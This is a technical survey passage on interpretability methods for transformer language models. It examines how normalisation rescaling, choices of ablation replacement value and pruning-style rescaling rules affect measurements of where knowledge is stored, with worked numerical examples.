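Entropy neurons drew attention because they have large value vectors that barely distinguish one token from another. This was puzzling because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron with a large value vector should be doing something useful. Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer for such neurons by comparing each value vector's length with the variance of its effects on the logits across the vocabulary, which is zero for a vector that raises all logits equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. They selected six of these neurons for closer study.

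These neurons write along the few directions that hardly affect the logits, so they act by changing the stream's length. The researchers tested whether this geometry predicted the effect of ablation. For every last-layer neuron in GPT-2 small, they measured how much of its value vector lay in the 12 weakest directions, and how much of its effect on the loss disappeared when they froze the divisor. The neurons with the largest share in the weak directions also lost the most of their effect. LLaMA2 7B has similar neurons, which write mainly into the weakest 1 per cent of directions. Mean-ablating them changed the model's confidence but seldom changed which token it ranked first.

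One use of entropy neurons is to handle repeated text. When a passage begins to repeat, the model assigns a high probability to the repetition continuing, and entropy neurons lower that probability. This reduces the loss where the repetition stops but increases it where the repetition continues. On a test of factual recall, removing these neurons could change the probability of a correct answer without erasing the model's knowledge of the fact.

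Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the whole prediction towards or away from token frequencies in the training text. These neurons change the logits directly, so freezing the normaliser would not remove their effect. A drop in confidence that remains when the normaliser is frozen therefore does not prove that knowledge was lost.

Entropy neurons no longer have an effect in the GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to work with constant divisors. This nearly follows from the design, because the neurons can still lengthen the residual stream but its length no longer sets the divisor. The researchers replaced one divisor at a time, since replacing them all at once damaged the models beyond repair. After 300 to 800 steps of fine-tuning, the models' loss on a filtered set of texts was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's.

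Loss increased only slightly, which shows that GPT-2 can predict text well without this way of controlling confidence. But on the unfiltered Pile, the modified version of GPT-2 XL, the largest model, had an average loss of about 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, even though the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). Baroni and colleagues attribute this to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences that the filtered set leaves out. A divisor that grew with the residual stream might have limited the loss, though they did not test this on those sequences.

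### Freezing the normaliser in a known circuit

Attention heads in GPT-2 small offer the clearest comparison between rescaling and a known response. The model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three heads that copy this name to the output and eight backup heads that take over when those three are removed.

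In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroing the three main heads reduced the gap between the logits of the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct effect of the eight backup heads on this gap rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Rescaling alone could explain this rise only if the divisor fell to about a third of its original value. Rescaling alone also could not have changed the combined contribution of all the other heads from −0.77 to +0.39, because multiplying by a positive factor preserves the sign.

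The method under test is meant to find backup heads when they aren't known in advance. It ablates each of the other 141 heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads removed, and scores the head by how much its effect has grown. A smaller divisor could distort this score by making every head's effect on the logits larger. Because the score uses the square of the change in the logits, a factor of 1.05 at the final normaliser would add about 10 per cent to the measured effect of an otherwise unchanged head. A head with a large effect in the intact model might then look like a backup.

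To test for this, the researchers froze the divisors, which raised the ranking's area under the ROC curve from 0.941 to 0.983. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. Freezing the mean subtraction as well gave an area of 0.978.

When the divisors were frozen, the backup heads kept 81 per cent of their growth, with the average falling from 0.076 to 0.062. Average growth in the other heads fell about twice as far, from −0.001 to −0.030. The changing divisors had therefore made the two groups harder to tell apart. This evidence comes from one well-studied circuit with only eight known backups, although the result was stable across four sets of 96 prompts.

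### Changing the value of one neuron

Ahmad and colleagues studied compensation between MLP neurons in larger, newer models. Their audit of the normaliser covered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 50 pairs of true and false statements per model. In each model, they took one or two neurons that together account for more than half of the true-or-false verdict and replaced each neuron's coefficient with its value on the opposite statement. They then repeated the experiment with changes two, three and four times as large.

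They recorded the size of the final stream in every run. With the ordinary swap, the final normaliser multiplied the surviving contributions by between 0.992 and 1.024 in five of the six combinations of model and statement type, and by 1.080 in the sixth, false statements in Gemma. When the swap was four times as large, the factors ranged from 0.890 to 1.157, so the stream sometimes grew and sometimes shrank.

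The 4.5 per cent comes from comparing these factors with the change in a later neuron's contribution to the verdict. In Qwen, one neuron opposed the verdict on true statements, with a contribution of −2.86. At four times the swap, its contribution had risen by 6.94 and was supporting the verdict. If the final normaliser had only multiplied the original contribution by 0.890, the change would have been

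$$(0.890 - 1)\times(-2.86) \approx 0.315,$$

which is 4.5 per cent of 6.94. This was the largest share in any of the 12 cases that Ahmad and colleagues tabulated, covering three neurons, both statement types and two sizes of swap. In half of those cases rescaling predicted a change in the wrong direction. For swaps of the ordinary size, the largest share was 0.6 per cent.

The calculation accounts only for the final normaliser. In Llama, the disturbed neuron is in layer 18 and the responding neuron is in layer 23, so several normalisers lie between them. If the swap changes the divisor in one of these, that can change the responding neuron's coefficient, which counts in the audit as a change in what the model computes. Ahmad and colleagues do not determine how much of the response comes from changed coefficients and how much from different routes through later components. Their result is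 strong evidence that the final divisor does not cause this compensation, but it does not limit how much earlier divisors could contribute.

### Why 30 per cent and 4.5 per cent can both be right

The two figures differ mainly because rescaling multiplies a different quantity in each calculation. Rushing and Nanda measure the normaliser's effect on the logit of the correct token, which combines contributions from the whole model, and compare it with the direct effect of one head. Ahmad and colleagues measure the normaliser's effect on the contribution of one later neuron and compare it with the neuron's total change.

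The same change in the final divisor can be a large part of one kind of compensation and a negligible part of the other. Suppose the divisor shrinks enough to multiply everything by 1.02. A logit of 10 gains 0.2, which offsets 20 per cent of the loss if the removed head had a direct effect of 1. The same factor changes the Qwen neuron's contribution of −2.86 by about −0.06, which is less than 1 per cent of 6.94 and has the wrong sign.

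The ablations also differ in that Rushing and Nanda's replacements usually reduced the norm of the residual stream, whereas swaps can increase it. Ahmad and colleagues say they would still freeze the normalization divisor if their experiment deleted a neuron.

The two figures are also different statistics. The 30 per cent is a capped average over tokens, seen across many heads in GPT-2, Pythia and the original Llama, whereas the 4.5 per cent is the maximum for three selected neurons in instruction-tuned models. Comparing them therefore does not show that the scale effect has become smaller in newer models.

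The papers disagree about the rest of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda doubt that it has a single explanation, while Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating neurons already oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less when the disturbance weakens it.

### From single components to masks over value vectors

Masking studies zero many MLP neurons at once, but the measurements of zeroing described here cover only one or three attention heads at a time. The measurements on MLP neurons used mean-ablation or swaps instead. Neither set directly estimates the scale effect of masking hundreds or thousands of value vectors.

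The mechanism at the final normaliser applies to MLP neurons as well as attention heads, because the divisor depends only on the vector the normaliser receives, whichever component wrote it. Rushing and Nanda note that it works the same way with RMSNorm, which LLaMA uses. However, the percentages for heads don't apply to neurons. A head in GPT-2 small is one of 12 in its layer, while an MLP neuron is one of 3,072, so removing a typical neuron should change the divisor much less. Stolfo and colleagues' result for 100 random neurons is consistent with this.

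Small individual effects can add up to a large one. Suppose that each of 1,000 value-vector contributions in the last MLP layer has a component along the residual stream equal to 0.01 per cent of the stream's length. Removing one would barely change the divisor, but removing all 1,000 would shorten the stream by 10 per cent in its original direction. Anything the mask removed at right angles to the stream would offset part of that shortening. If about half of the contributions pointed against the stream instead, their components along it could nearly cancel. Testing neurons one at a time cannot show which of these happens under a particular mask.

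A mask that extends to the last layer may also include entropy neurons, which have an unusually strong influence on the divisor. Two masks of the same size could therefore affect the model's confidence very differently if one contains more entropy neurons. For masks in earlier layers, measuring the final divisor captures only part of the effect.

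## Which value should replace a removed activation?

A mask does not have to set coefficients to zero. If a researcher replaces the coefficient $m_j$ of every neuron in a set $S$ with some other number $c_j$, the layer's output becomes

$$M' = \sum_{j \notin S} m_j v_j + \sum_{j \in S} c_j v_j.$$

Zero-ablation sets each $c_j$ to zero, so the second sum vanishes. Mean-ablation uses each neuron's average coefficient, peak ablation uses its most common one, and optimal ablation uses the constants that degrade the model's predictions least. Each of these methods keeps $c_j$ the same for every prompt, so all four delete all the information the masked coefficients carried about the input. If two constants give different accuracies under the same mask, the difference cannot come from one of them deleting more knowledge. Resample ablation instead takes $c_j$ from a run on another input, which adds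 information about that input.

The methods also differ in how they change a coefficient's mean and its typical size, measured by its mean square. In the table, $\sigma_j^2$ is the coefficient's variance over a reference dataset, and the donor inputs for resampling come from the same dataset.

| Replacement | Value of $c_j$ | Average afterwards | Average square afterwards | What the researcher must choose |
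|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $m_j$ | $\bar m_j$ | $\bar m_j^2 + \sigma_j^2$ | nothing |
| Zero | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ | nothing |
| Mean | $\bar m_j$ | $\bar m_j$ | $\bar m_j^2$ | dataset |
| Peak | most common value $p_j$ | $p_j$ | $p_j^2$ | dataset, width of the bins |
| Resample | $m_j$ on another input | $\bar m_j$ | $\bar m_j^2 + \sigma_j^2$ | source of the other inputs |
| Optimal | loss-minimising $a_j^*$ | $a_j^*$ | $(a_j^*)^2$ | dataset, loss function |

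### Moving the mean into the bias

When the replacements are constants, the second sum in $M'$ is a fixed vector, and the layer could just as well add it as part of its output bias. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, use this to shrink networks. They delete the neurons in $S$ altogether and change the bias from $b$ to

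$$b' = b + \sum_{j \in S} \bar m_j v_j.$$

The result is identical to mean-ablation. Zeroing is the same deletion with the old bias left in place.

Their test on DeiT-Base, an image-classification transformer, shows how much the fixed vector can matter. They removed the half of the MLP neurons whose activations varied least. Accuracy fell from 81.73 to 26.04 per cent when they simply deleted the neurons, but only to 66.40 per cent when they also moved the mean activations into the bias. Both networks lost the same neurons, so the 40-point difference comes from the missing fixed vector. Treating the whole fall to 26.04 per cent as a measure of what the neurons stored would greatly overestimate it.

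The gap is probably smaller for neurons that a researcher picks because they respond to particular facts. Berisha and colleagues chose neurons with low variance, and for those the mean is close to the true activation on almost every input. Replacing a coefficient with a constant $c$ causes an average squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}[(m_j - c)^2] = \sigma_j^2 + (\bar m_j - c)^2.$$

Replacing an activation with its mean removes the second term of the error and leaves the variance, which is why Berisha and colleagues use variance to decide what to delete. The error in the layer's output also depends on the length of $v_j$, which their criterion ignores. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, the two networks reached 80.62 and 80.99 per cent, so fine-tuning had adjusted the remaining weights to make up for nearly all of the missing constant. Masking experiments don't retrain the model, so they don't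 correct this error.

### Why an average vector can be too short

In the three-coordinate example, the residual stream is $(2,1,2)$ and the researcher removes the contribution $(0,0,2)$. Suppose this contribution averages $(0,0,1.8)$ over the reference data. Mean-ablation then gives a stream of $(2,1,1.8)$, whose length is 2.87 instead of 3. The logit gap between A and B is 2.09, and the probability of A rises only from 0.881 to 0.890, whereas zeroing raised it to 0.936.

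Mean-ablation works well here because the contribution on this prompt is near its average. But suppose the neuron writes $(0,0,2)$ on half of the inputs and $(0,0,-2)$ on the other half. These vectors cancel, so their average is zero and mean-ablation is the same as zero-ablation. It raises the probability of A to 0.936, even though the third coordinate has no bearing on either answer.

SwiGLU neurons can cancel in this way because their coefficients take either sign. A single ReLU neuron can't cancel itself, but the average for a group of ReLU neurons can still be shorter than the vectors being averaged if different neurons fire on different inputs. If one input produces $(2,0,0)$ and another $(0,2,0)$, each vector has length 2, but their average, $(1,1,0)$, has length 1.41.

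We can compare the effects of three replacements on the residual stream just after the masked layer. Let $u$ be the sum of the masked terms and $s$ everything else in the stream, with bars for averages over the reference data. Let $V = \mathbb{E}|u|^2 - |\bar u|^2$, which measures how much the removed vector varies, and $C = \mathbb{E}[s \cdot u] - \bar s \cdot \bar u$, which is positive if $u$ and $s$ tend to depart from their averages in the same direction. The average squared length of the stream then falls by

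$$\begin{aligned}
\text{resample:}\quad & 2C\\
\text{mean:}\quad & 2C + V\\
\text{zero:}\quad & 2C + V + |\bar s + \bar u|^2 - |\bar s|^2.
\end{aligned}$$

Since $V$ is never negative, mean-ablation shortens the residual stream at least as much as resampling does. Zeroing shortens it further unless the average removed vector was cancelling part of the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda's results for a Pythia head fit this order. Removing the head shrank the LayerNorm divisor least often with resampling and most often with zeroing.

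Resampling preserves the typical length of $u$ only if all masked neurons take their values from the same donor input. If each neuron takes its value from a different input, the combination may be one the model never produces. Even with a single donor, the stream loses the $2C$ term, because the donor's vector has no particular relation to the rest of the current stream.

### Resampling and the reference data

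Resampling has a better record on length, but it also inserts information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information the model needs, while spoofing adds false information that either makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or contradicts information from the other components.

Their example is a classifier that uses one component to distinguish two possible inputs. If the component's information is removed, the model should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss is infinite. The same could happen on a question about a composer's birthplace when the donor prompt is about another composer. The masked neurons may then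 promote the other composer's birthplace over the correct one, an error that zeroing would not have introduced.

Resampling and mean-ablation both depend on the reference data. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these methods delete only the information that varies across the dataset. If every reference prompt asks for a composer's birthplace, the average activation still indicates that the answer should be a place, and mean-ablation removes only what distinguishes one composer from another. Averaging over general text would remove both. The composer prompts therefore suit a study of how the model distinguishes composers, and general text suits one that also covers how it represents the type of answer.

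The number of reference prompts also matters, because an average over too few can still contain information about the answer. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position, using prompts of different lengths. Only the longest prompt had a token at the last position, so the mean there would have equaled that prompt's own activation, and replacing the activation with it would have removed nothing. They avoided this by computing one mean across the later positions.

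Zeroing needs no reference data and gives the same result for any researcher with the same model and mask. It would also be the natural replacement in a network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, because later layers would have learned to treat zero as the absence of information. However, Li and Janson note that dropout encourages a network to store the same thing in several places, which makes its behaviour harder to localise.

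In their own zero-ablation runs, they also left the first token position unchanged. It holds a fixed padding token whose activations are the same for every prompt, and attention heads may read from it when no other token gives a strong signal. A researcher who zeroes value vectors in the stored weights cannot exempt that position, because the change applies at every position.

### Peak ablation and the test on attention neurons

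Pochinkov and colleagues proposed peak ablation as a way to set a neuron to its default state. They sort the neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins of equal width, find the bin with the most activations, and use its midpoint as the replacement value.

In 2024 they compared replacement with peak values to the older methods on the neurons of attention layers, meaning here the entries of the vector that each head assembles from other token positions. They ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10 per cent, using three different random selections, and measured how often the model's first choice for the next token was right. The intact Mistral 7B, a 2023 language model, scored 60.05 per cent on text from the Pile. With half of its attention neurons ablated, it scored 51.30 per cent with peak values, 49.71 with means and 48.03 with zeros. It scored far lower with resampling: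 27.01 per cent when the replacement activations came from random characters, 26.10 from random tokens, and 17.93 from text written by another language model.

The three constants gave similar results because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero, so their mean and most common value are both zero. The differences come from the minority centred elsewhere.

The symmetric case also helps explain why resampling did so badly. If a coefficient has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, replacing it with zero causes an average squared error of $\sigma^2$. Replacing it with an independent draw from the same distribution causes an error of $2\sigma^2$, because the variance of the draw adds to the variance of the original value. Pochinkov and colleagues' experiment also used random characters, which are unlike the test text, so it overstates the harm that resampling from ordinary text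 would do.

Peak ablation did not always perform best. In a vision transformer with half the neurons ablated, accuracy was between 47.72 and 48.65 per cent for all three constants, a difference well within the variation between random selections. With 90 per cent of the attention neurons ablated in RoBERTa, a model that predicts missing words, accuracy was 11.20 per cent with zeroing and 6.37 per cent with peak ablation. The ranking can also depend on the measure. At the same level of ablation in Mistral, the mean gave higher accuracy than zero (10.84 against 9.53 per cent) but also a higher loss (6.87 against 6.75).

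For MLP neurons, the methods are likely to disagree more. Suppose a ReLU coefficient is 0 on 80 per cent of tokens and 5 on the rest. Its most common value is 0 and its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Peak ablation is almost the same as zeroing and removes the neuron's average contribution. Mean-ablation keeps that contribution but adds a weak signal on the 80 per cent of tokens where the coefficient was 0. Many real ReLU neurons are similar, since their coefficients are often exactly zero.

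### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have performed without the component. Let $f(x)$ be the intact model's prediction for an input $x$, and $f(x; a)$ its prediction when the component has the constant value $a$. Optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(f(x; a), f(x)\big),$$

where the loss $L$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

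By definition, the optimal constant gives the lowest average loss of any constant. Its average loss is also no higher than that of resampling from inputs chosen independently of the prompt, because resampling's average loss is the average of the losses that each donor value would cause if used as a constant. All these methods delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the optimum to spoofing.

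They measured this loss in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task from the previous section, ablating each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers separately. The average loss was 0.0584 with zero, 0.0559 with resampling and 0.0405 with the mean, but only 0.0035 with the optimal constant. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1 per cent of the loss from zeroing and 33.0 per cent of the loss from mean-ablation. By their reasoning, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from losing the information it carried. Zeroing also ranked the components differently, so the choice of replacement value can affect claims about where knowledge is stored. They tested only whole components on one narrow task, so the percentages may not hold for masks over individual neurons.

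Some of this additional damage comes from changing the divisor. In the example where a neuron writes $(0,0,2)$ or $(0,0,-2)$ with equal frequency, a constant contribution of $(0,0,2)$ keeps the stream's length at 3 on every input and leaves the prediction unchanged. The optimal loss is therefore zero, as it should be, because neither answer depends on the third coordinate. Mean-ablation gives a nonzero loss because it shortens the stream and so changes the divisor. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the later computation is linear in the replaced value and the loss is a squared distance. A normaliser makes that computation nonlinear, so the guarantee no longer holds.

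Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest loss on a particular dataset, whether or not it preserves the mean or the length. That constant can itself supply an answer. If most of the composers in a test set were born in Vienna, the best constant might promote "Vienna", and the masked neurons would seem to matter less than they do. The method also takes more work, because the researcher has to repeat the search for each new mask.

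### Where each value falls on the dose axis

On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use for replacement values, $+1$ is the neuron's coefficient $a$ on a given statement and $-1$ is its coefficient $a'$ on the opposite one. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, setting the coefficient to $c$ puts the neuron at a position, or dose, of

$$\lambda(c) = \frac{2(m - c)}{\Delta}.$$

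For the earlier pair with coefficients 5 and 3, zeroing gives a dose of $-4$ on the true statement. If the neuron's mean over the dataset is 4.5, mean-ablation gives a dose of $+0.5$, which leaves half of the "true" signal.

The dose varies from pair to pair because the midpoint and the contrast do. If another pair has coefficients 4.1 and 3.9, the same two replacements give doses of $-40$ and $+5$. Ahmad and colleagues found that neurons specialised for the task rarely have a midpoint of zero, so zeroing them is seldom neutral. Mean-ablation is neutral on average if the reference data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but individual doses in their data reached 5.1 in size. With either replacement, the shift in the signal therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and the researcher does not control it. A large dose can still be a small change in absolute terms. In the second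 pair, the dose of $+5$ changes the coefficient only from 4.1 to 4.5.

An unbalanced dataset can make mean-ablation leave the signal intact. If a fraction $q$ of the reference statements belong to the same class as the statement under test, the average dose is $2q - 1$. With only true statements in the reference data, the average dose on a true statement is $+1$, the same as no intervention. Resampling from a balanced set gives a dose of $+1$ or $-1$ with roughly equal probability, since the donor is equally likely to come from either class.

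The dose matters for what the rest of the model does. In four instruction-tuned models, Ahmad and colleagues set the neurons that carry most of the verdict to various doses and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to it. Between $-1$ and $+1$, the contribution followed an approximately straight line, which they call an affine law:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

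The intercept $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the earlier neuron is at the midpoint, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is its sensitivity to the dose. Lines fitted to doses of $+1$, $0$ and $-1$ had a median error of 9 per cent of a unit's response range when tested at $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so they support the verdict more as the earlier signal weakens. Two experiments that ablate the same neuron with different values will therefore record different amounts of compensation, even if the model responds by the same rule in both.

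Under this law, replacing the activation with any constant removes the neuron's contribution to distinguishing true from false, in agreement with Li and Janson. But the constant can still bias the model towards one answer. In the pair with coefficients 5 and 3, zeroing pushes the model towards "false" on both statements. Accuracy might therefore drop sharply on a test of only true statements but not at all on a test of only false ones.

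The evidence for the affine law comes mainly from one kind of question, with the answer read at a single token, and from units that visibly promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion task also followed the law. The law is an extrapolation for doses above 1 or below $-1$. Responses level off below $-1$, so it does not predict the effect of a dose such as $-4$. A question with many possible answers, such as where someone was born, has no single opposite answer, so the dose depends on which later component reads the neuron. Doses also do not simply add up under a mask that covers many neurons. In models where two neurons carried the verdict, giving both a low dose moved the later units by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

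## How can the surviving vectors be rescaled, and what does each rule preserve?

A replacement value changes what the masked neurons write and leaves the other neurons alone. Rescaling does the reverse: the masked neurons write nothing, and the researcher strengthens the surviving ones to make up for it. If $K$ is the set of surviving neurons, zeroing leaves the output $M' = \sum_{j \in K} m_j v_j$, and the simplest rules multiply this by a single factor:

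$$M'' = \beta M'.$$

Most rules for rescaling the surviving vectors come from pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. The rules preserve different properties of the original output.

| Rule | What it changes | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the kept fraction $q$ | multiplies the survivors by $1/q$ | the layer's output, averaged over random masks |
| Match the norm | multiplies the survivors by a new factor at each token | the length of the layer's output at each token |
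| One calibrated factor | multiplies the stream by a constant | the average magnitude of the stream over sample text |
| Least squares | gives each surviving value vector its own correction | the output itself, as closely as the survivors allow |

If the layer has an output bias, the researcher also has to decide whether $\beta$ multiplies it. The calculations below leave the bias out.

### Dividing by the kept fraction

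Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, proposed switching off randomly chosen neurons during training, so that neurons do not come to depend too closely on one another. The common implementation, inverted dropout, also divides the surviving activations by the fraction $q$ of neurons that it keeps on average. Let $z_j$ be 1 if neuron $j$ survives and 0 if it does not. If each neuron survives with probability $q$, then

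$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{q}\sum_j z_j m_j v_j\Big] = \frac{1}{q}\sum_j q\, m_j v_j = M.$$

The average runs over random masks, with the input held fixed. Under any one mask the output differs from $M$, and these differences add to its average squared length:

$$\mathbb{E}|M''|^2 = |M|^2 + \frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j m_j^2 |v_j|^2.$$

The rule therefore preserves the average vector but makes the typical vector too long, by an amount that depends on the directions of the contributions. Suppose a layer adds 100 contributions of length 1 and a mask keeps 80 of them, so that $q = 0.8$ and the rule multiplies the output by $1/q = 1.25$. If the contributions are at right angles to one another, the intact output has length $\sqrt{100} = 10$ and the masked output has length $\sqrt{80} \approx 8.94$, which is 0.894 of the original. Dividing by $q$ raises it to 1.118 times the original. If the contributions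 all point in the same direction, zeroing reduces the length to 0.8 of the original and dividing by $q$ restores it exactly.

When a layer adds many vectors, a small positive cosine between them is enough to make the length of the sum change almost as it would if they were parallel. If every pair of the 100 contributions had a cosine of 0.1, zeroing would leave the sum at 0.808 of its original length, and dividing by $q$ would bring it to 1.010.

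Researchers looking for stored knowledge choose vectors that are active on the fact instead of removing them at random, so the guarantee fails. For example, if ten neurons write in the same direction, two with a strength of 5 and eight with a strength of 0.5, their total is 14. Dividing the survivors by 0.8 preserves that total on average across all ways of removing two neurons. But removing the two strong neurons leaves 4, which is rescaled only to 5, while removing two weak ones leaves 13, which is rescaled to 16.25. In a ReLU layer, all the removed neurons may be inactive on the prompt. Zeroing them then changes nothing, and dividing by $q$ enlarges an output that needed no correction.

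Preserving the average is not always enough, even when the removal is random. In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then applied inverted dropout at test time with a fresh random mask on every run. For networks trained with a dropout rate of 10 per cent, once the test-time rate passed about 60 per cent, more training data made the loss worse and accuracy fell towards the 10 per cent expected from guessing. For networks trained with a rate of 50 per cent, the threshold was about 83 per cent. The rescaling preserves the expected value of a masked layer's output, but the next layer applies a nonlinear function to that output, and the average result of a nonlinear function generally differs from its result on the average input.

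### Random and selected removals compared

Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, tested the kept-fraction rule on both kinds of removal in recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time. They trained 24 networks of 512 neurons on eight tasks involving working memory, timing and sequences. They then removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections without retraining, and measured the share of its original accuracy that each network kept, averaged over that range.

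The reported differences imply that random deletion without rescaling kept only about 9 per cent of performance, and that dividing the surviving connections by the kept fraction raised this to 65 per cent. Deleting the weakest connections without rescaling kept about 69 per cent, but the same division cut this to 8 per cent. This is probably because the strongest connections already hold most of the network's total weight, so doubling them after removing half the connections is far too large a correction.

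Senthil and Chaudhuri also tried gentler corrections after deleting the weakest connections. Multiplying the surviving weights by one constant to restore the total absolute weight kept 35 per cent of performance. Restoring each neuron's total incoming weight also kept 35 per cent, and restoring its total outgoing weight kept 36 per cent. All three corrections restored some measure of the network's overall drive, but they did much worse than leaving the surviving weights unchanged.

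Noise-prune, the most successful rule in the main comparison, also strengthens the surviving connections, but each by its own factor. It gives every connection a survival probability, which is higher if the connection is strong and lower if the way its two neurons fluctuate under noise suggests that it is redundant. It then selects the survivors at random using these probabilities and divides each survivor's strength by its probability. The pruned networks kept 86 per cent of their performance. With the same probabilities but a single global factor, they kept only 9 or 30 per cent, depending on the factor. Restoring overall drive therefore does not explain why sampling and rescaling works.

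Even here the full theoretical correction was too strong. At 70 per cent removal, the median factor was 2.3, but the largest factor in each network averaged 872. Capping the factors at 3.7 raised average retention by a further 2.7 percentage points. Recurrent networks may exaggerate the harm from overcorrection, because they feed the enlarged signal back into themselves and the ones in this study have no normaliser to limit it. The study also removed connections rather than value vectors. Still, it directly shows that the same factor can restore a network's performance after random removal but severely damage it after selective removal.

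### Matching the length of the layer's output

A researcher who has run the intact model on the same prompt can correct the length exactly. At each token position $t$, norm matching uses the factor

$$\beta_t = \frac{|M_t|}{|M'_t|}.$$

This works for any mask, random or selected, as long as $M'_t$ is not zero. If the survivors nearly cancel, the factor becomes enormous and amplifies the small remainder. Because the factor changes from token to token, it cannot be built into the stored weights. In Gemma 2, the normaliser at the output of each layer makes much the same correction automatically.

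Norm matching preserves the length of what the layer adds, but not its direction or the length of the residual stream. In the three-coordinate example, suppose the stream before the MLP layer is $(1,1,0)$. One neuron adds $(1,0,0)$ and another adds $(0,0,2)$, so the stream becomes $(2,1,2)$ and answer A has a probability of 0.881. Zeroing the second neuron leaves $(2,1,0)$ and raises the probability to 0.936.

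Scaling the whole stream back to its old length of 3 would not change this, because the final normaliser divides the factor out. Matching the norm of the layer's output does change the result. That output was $(1,0,2)$, with a length of 2.236, and is now $(1,0,0)$, with a length of 1, so the rule multiplies the surviving vector by 2.236 and the stream becomes $(3.236, 1, 0)$. The logits are 5.73 for A and 1.77 for B, and the probability of A is 0.981, which is further from the intact value than with plain zeroing. Dividing by the fraction of neurons kept, here one of two, multiplies the surviving vector by 2 and gives a similar probability of 0.978.

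In that example, the surviving neuron favoured A. Suppose instead that the earlier stream is $(2,0,0)$ and the surviving neuron writes $(0,1,0)$. The intact stream is still $(2,1,2)$, and zeroing still gives A a probability of 0.936. But norm matching produces $(2, 2.236, 0)$, with logits of 4 for A and 4.47 for B. The probability of A drops to 0.384, so the model gives the wrong answer, although the removed vector had no direct effect on either answer.

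In this second case the stream's length is 3, as it was in the intact model, so the final divisor is unchanged. Freezing the normaliser also holds the divisor at 3, but it gives the original probability of 0.881 because it leaves the surviving vectors at their old strength. Rescaling those vectors is a second intervention on top of the removal, and it amplifies whatever effect they have on the answer.

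The geometry behind this is general. Of all the multiples of $M'$, the one closest to the old output $M$ uses the factor

$$\beta^* = \frac{M \cdot M'}{|M'|^2}.$$

If the sum of the removed vectors is at right angles to $M'$, this factor is 1. Any rescaling then moves the layer's output further from the original, even though it may bring the length closer. In the example, the zeroed output is 2 away from the original and the norm-matched output is 2.35 away. Rescaling helps to reproduce the output only when the surviving vectors point partly in the same direction as the removed ones.

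### One factor from calibration data

A fixed factor avoids the need for an intact run on every prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PRUNE & COMP*, use one to repair language models after deleting whole layers, each with its attention heads and all its value vectors. They found that every layer in LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B increases the magnitude of the residual stream, with the largest increase, of more than 70 per cent, in the early layers. If $X^{(\ell)}$ and $X^{(\ell+1)}$ are the streams before and after the layer to be deleted, their factor is

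$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \frac{\|X^{(\ell+1)}_{:,k}\|_1}{\|X^{(\ell)}_{:,k}\|_1}\right].$$

Here $C$ is the number of coordinates in the stream, and $\|X_{:,k}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of coordinate $k$ over a sample's tokens. Computing $\alpha$ used 128 text sequences of 2,048 tokens each.

After deleting the layer, they multiply the stream by $\alpha$ where the layer used to be. To avoid an extra step at run time, they build this factor into the stored weights by multiplying the token embeddings, and the attention output matrices and MLP down-projections of all earlier layers, by $\alpha$. This lengthens every earlier value vector by the same proportion. Since a normaliser's output doesn't depend on the size of its input, the earlier layers still compute what they did before.

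For the same reason, the next layer produces the same output with or without the factor, but the factor changes how large that output is relative to the rest of the stream. Suppose the stream has length 10, the deleted layer would have raised it to 12, and the next layer adds a vector of length 4. Without compensation, the added vector is 40 per cent as long as the stream, compared with 33 per cent in the intact model. Setting $\alpha$ to 1.2 scales the stream to length 12 and restores the original ratio. If the deleted layer were the model's last, no later layer would add to the stream, and the factor would have no effect on the logits.

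Chen and colleagues measured the benefit in perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. LLaMA-3-8B had a perplexity of 6.14 on WikiText-2. Deleting seven of its 32 layers raised this to 57.76, and compensation alone brought it back to 35.38. That undoes 43 per cent of the increase in perplexity, or 22 per cent of the increase in loss. The compensated model keeps only one number from each deleted layer, so a substantial part of the damage cannot have come from losing the layers' content.

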